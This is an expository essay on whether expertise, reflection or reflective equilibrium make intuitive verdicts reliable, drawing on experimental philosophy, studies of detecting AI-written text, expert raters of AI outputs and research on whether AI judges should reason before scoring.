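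She also points out that the studies did not show distortion in most philosophers. She estimates that the manipulations affected between a quarter and a half of them. The lower figure is the share who approved in one condition minus the share who approved in the other. As with framing effects on laypeople, this difference is only the minimum share affected.

Her more lasting point may be that expertise can take two forms. Philosophers might have better intuitions, or they might have ordinary intuitions and make better use of them by discarding the doubtful ones and checking the rest against each other. A questionnaire about single cases tests only how good the intuitions are. The original result about double effect, which seemed to show that philosophers also used their intuitions badly, is the one that failed to replicate.

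Egler and Ross (2018) argue in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* that philosophers may be experts about some kinds of cases and not others, because different mental processes produce different intuitions and are prone to different errors. Verdicts about who knows what seem to come from our everyday ability to work out what other people are thinking. This ability is prone to the "curse of knowledge", a tendency to treat less informed people as if they knew what we know. Verdicts on Push seem to depend more on emotion. A philosopher who has learned to guard against the curse of knowledge may therefore have no protection against error when she judges trolley cases.

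Philosophers also use imagined cases for different purposes. Some use a case to refute a theory, as Gettier did. Others use one to present a puzzle, such as whether a ship remains the same ship after all of its parts have been replaced. Others examine why a case produces a certain intuition and whether to trust that intuition. Egler and Ross think this critical use can uncover the very biases that experimenters worry about. They give the example of J. L. Austin's response to A. J. Ayer, who argued that because a straight stick looks bent in water, we must be directly aware of something other than the stick. Austin replied that people who argue this way overlook subtle differences between "looks", "seems" and "appears". On this view, paying close attention to ordinary words is a trained skill that protects philosophers from one kind of error.

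This defence is more credible because it claims less. Skill in diagnosing a misleading sentence about a stick is no reason to trust a quick verdict on Switch. Such skill would have to be tested separately for each use, as Weinberg and colleagues also demanded.

Elijah Chudnoff defends philosophers in another way in *Forming Impressions* (2020). He allows that they may have no special protection against irrelevant influences and no reliable way of filtering out bad intuitions afterwards. But they also draw distinctions, clarify meanings and propose analogies, which changes what seems true to them. Someone who reaches the Gödel case in *Naming and Necessity* has just read a lecture that prepares her for it, unlike someone who meets it in a survey. Evidence that an irrelevant factor influences survey answers does not show how that factor will combine with what she has learned from the lecture.

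A commenter on Chudnoff's summary of the book objected that these influences may make a verdict more compelling without making it more likely to be true. Chudnoff replied that it may be enough to know that distinctions often help, and that requiring independent proof in every case would be too strict. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects all intuitions, but the philosophers who knew the doctrine of double effect already had the main distinction between Push and Switch, and the order of the cases still influenced them. To test Chudnoff's proposal, researchers could give half of a group the relevant lecture to read, then vary an irrelevant factor and see whether it influences those readers less. If it did, that would show only that their verdicts were more stable, because Kripke's lecture could lead everyone to the same mistake.

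### Telling machine text from human text

Some judgements in AI have a known answer, such as whether a person or a machine wrote a text, so researchers can measure expertise in them directly. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked untrained people to make this judgement about stories, news articles and recipes. They did no better than chance when the machine was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and human and machine texts side by side. Accuracy rose to 55 per cent at best.

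In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are expert and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report much greater skill among frequent chatbot users. Participants read 300 non-fiction articles and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI-written articles had been paraphrased or "humanised" to avoid detection. People who rarely used chatbots did little better than chance.

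At 55 per cent accuracy, a verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If the majority vote of the five frequent users is right 299 times out of 300, on human and machine texts alike, the ratio is about 300. One error is too few to estimate this ratio precisely, but it is still far higher than 1.2.

The frequent users received no special training or feedback during the study. They had probably learned from using chatbots, which is unusually good practice because users know that a machine wrote each reply, so every reply is a correctly labelled example. They also read many texts that they know people wrote. Chatbots repeat certain vocabulary and structures, which gives users regular cues to learn. The brief training that Clark and colleagues tried offered only a handful of examples.

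The two studies used different models and texts, so practice does not explain the whole difference between their results. Russell and colleagues also did not assign people at random to become frequent users, and people who write with chatbots every day may have paid closer attention to prose to begin with. The skill may also go out of date. The articles came from models available by early 2025, and a developer can train a newer model to avoid the habits that made the older ones recognizable. Frequent users of the newer model may learn its habits, but someone who learned on the old one may stay confident after their cues have stopped working.

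### How far do professional raters agree?

Developers increasingly ask professionals to judge outputs in their own fields. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses, compared work by AI models with work by human professionals, without knowing which was which. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed about 71 per cent of the time. They assessed complete pieces of work, such as a legal brief or a care plan, so their judgements were not first reactions.

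That figure lies within the range that Broukhim and colleagues collected from other projects. The professionals may still have been better than other raters, since their task was much harder and several pieces of work may have been good in different ways. But professional status does not guarantee close agreement or accuracy. In the summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier described, experts at first agreed less than members of the public did, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* made mistakes.

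Some disagreement between professionals may come from what they have learned. One lawyer may prefer a cautious contract because she has seen bold ones fail in court, while another may prefer a short one because his clients never read long ones. Each has had feedback on a different outcome, so they may disagree if the developer asks only which contract is "better".

### Where training helps

A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's first reaction deserves extra weight. Practice helps most when people have made the same kind of judgement many times and have learned which ones were wrong from something other than their colleagues' opinions. Frequent chatbot users have had this kind of practice recognising machine text, although nobody set out to train them. Philosophers have had much more formal training, but little of it corrects their verdicts on cases in this way.

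The same expert can meet these conditions for one part of a task and not for another. A doctor who reads a chatbot's advice may notice at once that a dose is dangerous, because she has prescribed the drug for years and pharmacists have caught her mistakes. She may have no comparable experience of how a frightened patient reading the advice alone at night will react, since she rarely sees this. If a developer asks her for one overall score, it will combine her trained judgement of the dose with a guess about the patient's reaction.

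Experts who lack a track record can also build one. OpenAI could have its expert testers write down every vague misgiving about a new model before release, then check months later which models caused trouble. OpenAI and the testers who thought GPT-4o "felt" slightly off would then learn which of the testers' misgivings to trust.

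## Does thinking longer improve the verdict?

Participants in experiments on philosophical cases usually read a short story and answer a question about it, often quickly. Some philosophers object that they test theories against verdicts they reach after careful thought, so they see no reason to worry if snap answers change with the order of the cases. This reply is known as the reflection defence. Unlike the expertise defence, it does not depend on training, since anyone can stop and think.

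According to Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, a philosopher who says "we would not call this knowledge" is not predicting which box people will tick. She is making a claim about how they would answer if three conditions held:

1. They are competent users of the concept.
2. They consider the case in good conditions, with enough time and care, and without strong feelings getting in the way.
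3. Only the meaning of the words influences their answer, and not, for instance, whether it would sound odd or misleading to say.

Kauppinen calls answers that meet these conditions robust intuitions, and he thinks that surveys reveal only surface ones. He explains the difference with an example from Kripke. People who regularly forget to carry a digit when they add large numbers still mean addition by "plus", and they will admit the mistake if someone points it out. People may misapply "know" in the same way, and a survey would treat their mistake as part of what they mean by the word. To find out whether they had made a mistake, a researcher would have to discuss the answers with each person and see whether the person still gave the same verdict. Kauppinen says that this would no longer be a survey but a return to the method of Socrates.

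Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, requires answers to rest solely on competence with the concepts involved. He thinks this can take considerable reflection, because a concept such as knowledge is connected to many others. He allows four answers to a yes-or-no question about a case: yes, no, that the story gives too little information, and that the question rests on a false assumption. The survey about Gödel offered only two answers, so someone who thought neither was clearly right had to pick one.

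### Five experiments on time and effort

Kneer and colleagues tested two assumptions that they attribute to the reflection defence: that reflection changes people's verdicts, and that it brings them closer to the verdicts most philosophers give. They ran five online studies with 1,803 people in total. A control group simply read a story and answered. The researchers encouraged other groups to reflect in one of four ways:

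- **Delay.** Participants read advice to think carefully, and could not answer for 40 to 60 seconds.
- **Payment.** The researchers promised double pay for the right answer. (In fact, everyone in this group received it.)
- **Reasons.** Participants knew before they read the story that they would have to explain their answer in detail.
- **Puzzle.** Participants first solved a simple mathematical puzzle, which psychologists use to encourage analytical thinking.

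Two of the cases were Wanda's clock and Kripke's story about Gödel. In another, Kate has studied hard for a history exam, but her mind goes blank when she is asked when Queen Elizabeth died. She eventually answers 1603, without much conviction, and is right. In the control groups, more than 80 per cent of those asked whether Kate knew the date said yes, compared with only about 30 per cent of those asked whether she believed it, although most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it.

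The remaining case resembles Knobe's story about the company chairman. The head of a film studio approves a policy that will raise profits. In one version he has heard that it will also make the films artistically better, and in the other that it will make them worse. In both he says he doesn't care. People were more willing, by about one standard deviation, to say he knew the policy would make the films worse than to say he knew it would make them better. Few philosophers think that knowledge depends on whether the outcome is desirable.

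| Study | People | Case | Effect of encouraging reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 179 | Wanda | None detected |
| **2** | 264 | Wanda (payment and reasons only) | Payment made people more likely to say that she knows |
| **3** | 385 | Kate | None detected |
| **4** | 701 | The film studio | None detected |
| **5** | 274 | Gödel | None detected |

The result for payment went against the defence, because most philosophers say that Wanda does not know the time. But in the first study payment had seemed to move people towards the philosophers' verdict, and Kneer and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may be due to chance. The effect in the second study had a *p*-value of 0.004, so a difference at least this large would arise about once in 250 comparisons if payment had no effect. The five studies included 18 comparisons with a control group, so the chance of at least one such result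 was about 7 per cent even if nothing had any effect. People who had to give reasons were also further from the philosophers' view than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The studies could have missed small effects. The first had only about 36 people in each group, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. But the researchers had a good chance of detecting moderate effects, and they point out that a small effect would hardly help the defence. Even if reflection made people slightly less likely to say that Kate knew a date she didn't believe, most of them would still disagree with philosophers.

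People who chose to take longer gave much the same answers as people who answered quickly, and people who said they liked analytical thinking gave much the same answers as everyone else. However, Byrd, in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, cites two studies in which people who did better on tests of reflection were more likely to give the philosophers' verdict on Gettier cases. In a well-known question from such a test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many first think of 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Scores on such questions also depend on reading and mathematical ability, so the link does not establish that reflection changes verdicts on Gettier cases. Attempts to increase reflection directly have had what Byrd calls "underwhelming effects" on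 philosophical judgements.

### Why reflection might leave verdicts alone

Kneer and colleagues suggest that reflection changes people's answers mainly when they can recognise that their answer is wrong by their own standards. Anyone who adds up the prices of the bat and the ball can see that 10 cents is a mistake. Someone who says that Wanda knows the time has no comparable sum to check, so thinking for another minute may only help them find better arguments for what they already believe.

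It's also possible that the participants hardly reflected. A 40-second delay doesn't ensure that people think about the question, and the second study's reward of an extra 30 cents for a right answer may have been too small to make them try. Byrd describes reflection as stepping back from a first response and deliberately reconsidering it, which takes more than answering slowly. Kneer and colleagues reply that, counting earlier studies, researchers have now tried eight ways of identifying reflective people or encouraging reflection, and have found little support for the defence.

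Another possibility is that participants reflect without encouragement, so the control group was already giving considered answers. Kneer and colleagues accept that some people do this, but say that many answered too quickly for this to explain the results.

They measured improvement by agreement with philosophers, which is not the same as accuracy. If philosophers are wrong about Gödel, reflection that brought people closer to the philosophers' view would make people's verdicts worse. The evidence is no better for the more limited claim that reflection protects verdicts from irrelevant influences. Reflection did not noticeably shrink the gap in the film-studio case or remove the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers.

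### Does the defence need a richer kind of reflection?

The experiments tested thin reflection, which requires only attention, time and effort. Kauppinen's dialogue and Ludwig's pure conceptual competence are thicker standards. Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither, but they raise three objections to such standards.

They doubt that philosophers themselves hold a dialogue like Kauppinen's before judging a case. In one of Gettier's examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith is right, but only because he himself will get the job and happens to have ten coins too. Gettier and his readers conclude that Smith lacks knowledge without first working through a series of similar stories, and they compare cases afterwards to explain their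 verdict. If verdicts count only when they are reached through Socratic dialogue, many of those in philosophy books do not count either.

Another objection is that the defence should not succeed by definition. If a philosopher defines a reflective judgement as one free of certain biases, no experiment can find those biases in reflective judgements. She still has to show that people can make such judgements and recognise them when they do.

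Finally, Kneer and colleagues accuse defenders of a bait-and-switch. The reasonable-sounding idea that philosophy should rely on careful thought rather than gut reactions supports only thin reflection. Anyone who insists on judgements that come purely from conceptual competence needs a separate argument, and many philosophers doubt that such judgements exist.

Kauppinen has a partial answer to the complaint about Gettier. He uses dialogue to find out what other people mean by a word, but he thinks philosophers can also draw on what they have learned from using the word reflectively in everyday life. They therefore need not hold a dialogue before every verdict. Without one, though, they need some other reason to think a particular verdict is robust, since a surface intuition can feel just as convincing as a robust one.

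Researchers could test thick reflection by having trained interviewers, preferably ones who don't know the textbook answer, discuss a case with each participant. A philosopher who is sure that Wanda lacks knowledge may choose comparisons that lead participants to the same view, and it would then be hard to tell whether the philosopher had corrected their mistakes or simply persuaded them. Researchers would learn more by checking whether participants who talked to different interviewers, or read the cases in different orders, ended up agreeing with each other.

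### Asking the same person twice

Comparing separate groups can hide changes that go in opposite directions. The two-response method avoids this by asking each person twice. Participants first answer under time pressure, then consider the same problem for as long as they like and answer again. Suppose that 100 people judge in this way whether one may push the bystander off the bridge:

| | Approve at the end | Condemn at the end |
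|---|---|---|
| **Approved at first** | 40 | 5 |
| **Condemned at first** | 10 | 45 |

In the table, approval rises from 45 to 50 per cent, but 15 people change their answer. Of the 50 people who approve at the end, 40 approved from the start, so most of them did not need to overcome an initial reaction against pushing.

According to Joshua Greene's influential dual-process theory of moral judgement, a quick emotional reaction makes us oppose harming the bystander, while approving of the push usually takes slower reasoning about the number of lives. Bago and De Neys (2018) tested this theory with the two-response method in *The intuitive greater good*. They concluded that people who choose to save the greater number after deliberation usually made the same choice at first.

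Researchers have had a similar disagreement about generosity. Kneer and colleagues describe an experiment by David Rand and others in which people who had to wait before deciding gave less in an economic game. Rand and colleagues took this to mean that intuition favours cooperation and that reflection can undermine it. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys report seven two-response studies in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*. Their results challenge any theory in which people generally need to deliberate to correct a first impulse, whether selfish or generous.

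People may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent or to save effort, so the method could understate the effect deliberation would have had if they had not answered first. It cannot show whether people who change their minds are right to do so. In the example, the bottom left cell would include both someone who counts lives more carefully at the second attempt and someone who has talked herself out of a sound moral reaction.

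### When reasoning changes moral verdicts

Reflection seems to affect some moral judgements. *Dual processes and moral conflict* cites experiments in which limiting people's time or distracting them with a second task sometimes made them less likely to sacrifice one person to save several. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) also links reasoning to a preference for saving the greater number.

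In *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Simpson (2024) asked people about cases in which saving others required sacrificing either a stranger's life or their own. Someone who approves of killing one person to save five might care about the five, which is a utilitarian tendency, or might just be less troubled than most by killing. Simpson used a statistical method that estimates these tendencies separately. Telling people to rely on reason increased their utilitarian tendency in both kinds of dilemma, and a preregistered second study found the same effect. People with a stronger utilitarian tendency also gave more in an economic game, which suggests that the measure captures real moral concern.

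But an instruction to "rely on reason" may suggest an answer. A participant who thinks that reasoning means comparing numbers will tend to favour the option that saves more lives, even if she could have reasoned about rights or duties instead. The wider evidence is also mixed. Byrd notes that some studies have failed to replicate the link between reflection and moral judgement, and that others have linked reflection to judgements that it is wrong to harm one person to save several.

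Using these findings to support utilitarianism requires the weak assumption that reflection improves moral judgement. If people become more utilitarian when they think harder, and thinking harder improves judgement, the utilitarian answer is probably better. Greene has argued along these lines that utilitarian judgements are more reliable. Researchers know that reflection helps with the bat and the ball because they know the price of the ball, but nobody can check answers to Push in this way. As Byrd points out, it is not obvious that people who avoid tempting mistakes in arithmetic and logic will also reason better about philosophy.

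### How reasoning can make a judgement worse

Asking people for reasons can improve their judgements or make them worse. Kneer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became less overconfident when they had to list reasons for and against each answer before choosing. But they also cite a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock for the point that making people accountable for their judgements can strengthen some biases. The reasons people give may also have nothing to do with how they reached the original judgement. When Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose from a row of stockings, the shoppers picked those on the far right about four times as often as those on the far left. They explained their choices by the knit or the workmanship and didn't mention the position.

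Ambardekar, in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*, discusses Hilary Kornblith's case against reflection. Kornblith draws on many findings that people remember evidence for their views better than evidence against them, accept favourable evidence more easily, and look for evidence where they are likely to find support. He concludes that reflection often leaves a belief unchanged but makes the person more confident in it. That would be worse than not reflecting, because the belief is no more likely to be true and the person is less willing to give it up.

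Confidence in a verdict on an imagined case is weak evidence that the verdict is right, even after reflection, unless reflection could have changed the verdict. A philosopher might spend an afternoon thinking about Wanda and find five arguments that Wanda lacks knowledge. If the philosopher would have found five equally good arguments for the opposite verdict had she started from it, her arguments add no evidence beyond her first reaction.

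### Is it better to reflect together?

Ambardekar accepts Kornblith's findings for the sake of argument, but replies that they concern people who reflect alone. Other people are more likely than we are to disagree with our views, and they are better at finding faults in our arguments. In a study by Emmanuel Trouche and others, researchers tricked participants into thinking that arguments they had given earlier came from someone else. More than half of those who fell for the trick rejected their own arguments, and they were more likely to do so when the arguments were invalid. People therefore seem able to spot bad reasoning, but use this skill less on their own.

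The clearest evidence comes from problems with a definite answer. Ambardekar cites David McRaney's figures for a three-question test that includes questions like the bat-and-ball problem. When people take it alone, 83 per cent get at least one question wrong and about a third get all three wrong. McRaney reports that nobody gets any wrong when people work in groups of three or more.

This perfect record is surprising. McRaney's figures imply that people working alone answer at most about half of the questions correctly. If groups of three were formed at random, on average at least one in eight would have no member who could solve a given question alone. Groups sometimes find an answer that none of their members had, as Ambardekar notes, and larger groups are more likely to include someone who can solve the problem. But groups could do much better than individuals without being perfect, so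 the exact figure deserves some caution.

These groups also succeed because a member who finds the answer can prove it to the others, by adding up the prices to show that the ball costs 5 cents. A person who thinks that Wanda lacks knowledge can offer reasons, but cannot prove it to someone who disagrees. The discussion may end in agreement because the reasons were good, or because one speaker was more confident. Once members have persuaded each other, their verdicts are no longer independent.

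For questions without such proofs, Ambardekar puts more weight on differences between the members. He describes a neighbourhood in New Haven where residents, police, engineers and accountants met to discuss a series of muggings. They first considered posting a police car on the corner but eventually put solar lamps on a bridge, which he says worked remarkably well. The example shows how people with different backgrounds can widen the range of options, though nobody knows what the best member would have proposed alone. On moral, political and religious questions, encountering opposing arguments can make people hold their views more firmly.

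Ambardekar claims that reflecting with others does better in several respects than reflecting alone, but does not claim that it is reliable overall. This gives Kauppinen some reason to expect more from dialogue than from a 40-second delay. Dialogue should help most when the other person can point out something checkable, such as a detail the participant overlooked or an inconsistency with her earlier answers.

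### More time for raters

The benefit of extra time to someone rating AI outputs probably depends on what she can do with it. In ten minutes she can look up a date, run a program or read the document that a reply is meant to summarise. Her verdict is then likely to improve because she has new evidence. If she is choosing between two poems, she may notice more on a second reading, but she may also spend the time finding reasons for a preference she already has.

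A fair test would give similar raters the same outputs under different time limits, and include some outputs whose quality the researchers already know. Comparing quick and slow ratings from ordinary work could mislead, because people tend to spend longer on difficult items, where they may also make more mistakes. Wen and colleagues set a single three-minute limit for questions about stories, so their results cannot show what difference a fourth minute would make. When an output gives advice, a rater with extra time still cannot find out what will happen when somebody follows it.

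### Should an AI judge reason first?

Researchers can easily vary how much an AI judge reasons by giving the same model the same replies and changing only the instructions. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) did this with four language models from 2024. Each model judged once after writing a brief explanation and once without writing one. The researchers then checked whether the model favoured the reply that people had preferred.

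They also examined the probabilities behind each judgement. A language model that scores a reply from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every score, and developers usually take only the most likely one. Suppose reply A has a 70 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 30 per cent chance of getting 4, while reply B has a 90 per cent chance of 8 and a 10 per cent chance of 4. The replies tie if developers take the most likely score, which is 8 for both, but the average is 6.8 for A and 7.6 for B, so the probabilities of the lower scores contain useful information.

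When Wang and colleagues used these averages, the judges did better without reasoning first in 30 of 40 comparisons that involved giving scores. The results were different when the model had to name the better of two replies. These are some of the accuracy figures for one set of test questions, again using the full probabilities:

| Judge and task | Reasons first | Judges at once |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, scoring each reply separately** | 87.4% | 88.0% |
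| **Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each reply separately** | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| **GPT-4o, naming the better reply** | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, naming the better reply** | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| **Prometheus 2 7B, naming the better reply** | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o, the most capable of the four. The smaller models generally needed reasoning to compare two replies directly, and without it Prometheus did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that direct comparison is harder for a weak judge, so reasoning helps such a judge more than it hurts.

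They think the loss occurs because a written explanation commits the model to one line of thought. After explaining itself, the model puts most of its probability on a single score, even if it had earlier spread that probability across several. When GPT-4o scored replies separately, reasoning cut the average spread of its probabilities by more than half. A developer who takes only the most likely score discards most of the information in that spread anyway, so has less to lose by letting the model reason. These results come from older models that wrote short explanations when told to, so they may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length.

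## How do philosophers refine first reactions?

To get better evidence from first reactions, philosophers usually discard the ones people gave in bad conditions, then test the rest against general principles, other verdicts and findings about how people judge. They do this because thinking longer about a single case often doesn't change the verdict.

### Which verdicts should count?

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick set four tests for a moral claim that seems self-evident:

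1. Its terms must be clear and precise, because a vague claim can seem obvious only until someone asks what it means.
2. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection. This should exclude claims that people accept out of habit, strong feeling or respect for authority.
3. It must be consistent with the other claims that pass, since two claims that conflict cannot both be true.
4. Other competent people must not deny it. If someone does, and I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in her than in myself, I should lose confidence.

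Sidgwick found that the rules of everyday morality fail under close examination. "Keep your promises" seems obvious until we ask whether a promise binds someone who was tricked into making it, or whose situation has completely changed. The claims that survived were abstract. One was that whatever is right for me must be right for anyone in precisely similar circumstances. This principle is hard to deny, but it doesn't tell us whether Dr Smith, the medic who kills one soldier for his organs, acts wrongly.

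John Rawls wanted to use verdicts on particular cases, so he needed different filters. In a 1951 paper, he first specified whose verdicts to use. His competent judge is reasonably intelligent, knows ordinary facts, listens to both sides, is aware of her own prejudices and can imagine other people's interests. Rawls did not require her to hold any particular moral view, because that would have settled in advance what competent judges would say.

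He then restricted which of her verdicts to use. She must have looked into the facts, have nothing to gain or lose by her answer, and feel certain of it. The verdict should also be stable, meaning that other competent judges tend to give it too. She must not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle. If a utilitarian approves of what Dr Smith did because utilitarianism tells her to, her approval is no evidence for utilitarianism.

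Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives a shorter list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people must have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. The first condition excludes people who are badly informed, the second those who are frightened or upset, and the third those who stand to gain or lose. Rawls also discards verdicts that people give hesitantly. The immediate reaction of a calm, informed and disinterested reader could meet all of these conditions, because none of them excludes a verdict for being quick.

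Some philosophers think these filters remove too much. Joseph Raz objects that although we will probably give up a verdict later if we lack confidence in it, this is no reason to ignore it from the start. Carl Knight imagines someone with far-right commitments who is also faintly drawn to equality and liberty. A confidence filter would remove the verdicts that might have improved his view. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium is enough*, would drop the filter altogether.

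Others want a stricter filter that excludes any unjustified belief, but to apply it we would already have to know which moral beliefs are justified. The order effects on philosophers with supposedly stable opinions suggest that people can't always tell whether a verdict passes even the weaker filters.

### Reflective equilibrium, step by step

Nelson Goodman described the basic idea in the 1950s, when he asked what justifies the rules of logic. We trust a rule because it permits inferences we accept, and we trust an inference because it follows the rule. Goodman thought this circle was harmless as long as we change a rule when it permits an inference we cannot accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Rawls applied this procedure to ethics and called its end point reflective equilibrium.

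Suppose we judge that a bystander may divert the trolley in Switch, but that Dr Smith must not kill one soldier to save five. The principle "save as many lives as possible" fits the first verdict but not the second. Most people are too sure that the killing is wrong to give up that verdict, so we revise the principle.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make trolley cases famous, tried one such revision in a 2008 paper. *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium* (Rechnitzer, 2022) reconstructs her argument as a series of adjustments. Thomson proposes two principles: a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing one, and must not kill five if he can kill one instead. The second principle covers the driver of a runaway trolley because she thinks he will have killed the five if he does nothing, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die.

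| Case | Verdict at the start | "Save as many lives as possible" | Thomson's two principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dr Smith kills one soldier for his organs** | Wrong | Required | Wrong |
| **The driver turns his trolley from five people towards one** | Required | Required | Required |
| **A bystander diverts the trolley (Switch)** | Permissible | Required | Wrong |
| **A bystander pushes someone off the bridge (Push)** | Wrong | Required | Wrong |

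(In place of Dr Smith, Thomson has a judge who could save five hostages from rioters by having an innocent person executed.)

The new principles fit every verdict except the one on Switch. Thomson could simply have given up that verdict, but Rechnitzer argues that this would have been premature. The verdict seemed very plausible, and only a few others supported the principle that conflicted with it. Perhaps Push is wrong for some other reason, such as that pushing a man violates a right of his that throwing a switch does not. Thomson therefore looked at further cases:

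1. The bystander can turn the trolley onto the workman or onto himself. Thomson judges that if he isn't willing to die, he must not kill the workman instead.
2. The bystander can only turn it onto the workman, but he would not have sacrificed himself even if he could. Thomson thinks he still has no right to make someone else pay for a good deed when he would refuse to pay for it himself.
3. The bystander can only turn it onto the workman, but would gladly have died in his place. Morality does not require people to give up their lives to save five others, so the workman may refuse. The bystander therefore cannot impose the sacrifice on him.

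Thomson first judged that a bystander in Switch may divert the trolley, killing one person to save five. She later argued that this is impermissible both for bystanders who would be willing to die for the five and for those who wouldn't. Since every bystander belongs to one of these groups, she concluded that no bystander may divert the trolley, and reversed her verdict.

Rechnitzer thinks this reversal is defensible because it rests on several verdicts about very similar cases. But she concludes that Thomson did not reach a justified equilibrium. One weakness is that Thomson did not consider keeping the verdict on Switch and rejecting the principle, which is what she did in 1985. Someone who is sure about Switch could also reverse the argument and deny the judgement in the second case. A minister who would evade a tax if she had to pay it may be a hypocrite, but it doesn't follow that she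 is wrong to impose it.

### Adding background theories

A philosopher reaches what Rawls calls a narrow equilibrium when she finds principles that match her initial judgements, with only minor corrections. To reach a wide one, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from philosophy and the sciences. Rawls admits that nobody could consider every principle and argument, and he compares his own theory of justice with only a few alternatives.

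Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, requires the background theories to have some independent support. If a philosopher defends Thomson's first principle with a theory about people's ownership of their bodies, and her only reason to believe the theory is that Dr Smith acts wrongly, the theory adds no support beyond what that verdict already gave the principle. Research on order effects would meet Daniels's condition, because psychologists can find that verdicts on Switch change with the order of the cases without first deciding whether diverting the trolley is right. Their finding gives Thomson an independent reason to give up the verdict on Switch rather than the one on Push.

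### What the formal model shows

Critics have often complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to guide anyone. In reply, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned a simple version into a procedure that a computer can run. It gives every combination of a theory and a set of commitments a score:

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

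Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the person's current commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness measures how well the current commitments preserve the ones she started with. The computer finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The process always ends, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

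In one example, a person starts by accepting five claims, numbered 3 to 7. Principle 1 implies claims 3, 4 and 5 but contradicts claim 6. Principle 2 implies claims 5, 6 and 7 but contradicts claim 4. The five claims are consistent with each other, and there are two best positions that the person could reach from them:

| | At the start | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principle 1** | No stated view | Accepts | Rejects |
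| **Principle 2** | No stated view | Rejects | Accepts |
| **Claim 3** | Accepts | Accepts | No view |
| **Claim 4** | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Claim 5** | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| **Claim 6** | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| **Claim 7** | Accepts | No view | Accepts |

The two outcomes score equally well, and a random choice between tied options determines which one the computer reaches. In both, the person keeps three of her five claims, reverses one and drops another for the sake of a simpler theory. Her starting claims had implied that both principles were false. The model gives up verdicts this readily because systematicity has more than five times the weight of faithfulness. A larger weight on faithfulness would make it keep more of them, but nobody has shown which weights are correct. Philosophers who fit a curve to noisy verdicts face the same difficulty in deciding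 how much weight to give simplicity.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran two sets of 500 simulations, varying the starting commitments in the first and the weights in the second. The process ended at a position with the highest possible score in 95 per cent of the first set and 88 per cent of the second. In about 71 per cent of the first set and 57 per cent of the second, the final theory also implied all of the person's remaining commitments and nothing else. These simulations involved only seven sentences and their negations, whereas a moral theory covers far more. The score measures how well the parts of a position fit together, not whether the position is true.

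### Can a consistent prejudice survive?

The model shows how a prejudice could survive the process. If the person starts with only claims 3, 4 and 5, the computer adopts principle 1, which implies all three, and then extends her commitments to whatever else the principle implies. Suppose principle 1 is that her own group matters more than others, and the three claims are judgements that favour her group. She would then hold a general doctrine instead of three separate prejudices, with no conflict among her beliefs to alert her to a mistake.

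This model has no separate background theories, which a defender of wide equilibrium would expect to help. If her prejudice depends on false beliefs about the other group's intelligence, for instance, psychology can correct those beliefs. But a person may think that her own group matters more without basing this on any factual claim.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath use a more extreme example. A calm, well-informed and confident man with nothing to gain judges that morality requires killing people at random. His judgement passes Rawls's filters. He then follows the method without mistakes and reaches a coherent moral view that still requires random killing. It is hard to believe his view is justified.

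Knight compares this man to a scientist who seems to follow scientific procedure but reaches unreasonable conclusions because he is so committed to creationism. We would blame the scientist, not the scientific method. The comparison helps only to a point, because fossils can be evidence against creationism whatever the scientist believes, and it is less clear what could provide such independent evidence against a moral verdict. T. M. Scanlon replies that a person may search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the result. Scanlon thus avoids approving of the killer's view, but he largely concedes Kelly and McGrath's point that equilibrium is not enough for justification.

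Rechnitzer and Schmidt maintain that the method can secure reasonable commitments without a strong filter at the start. On Rechnitzer's own account, a position's commitments must fit together, and some of them must also have credibility that does not come from the process itself, for example because they accommodate observations, intuitions or other people's testimony. This requirement gives her a reason to criticise the killer, since almost everyone else's testimony is against him. The requirement helps less against a prejudice that a whole society shares.

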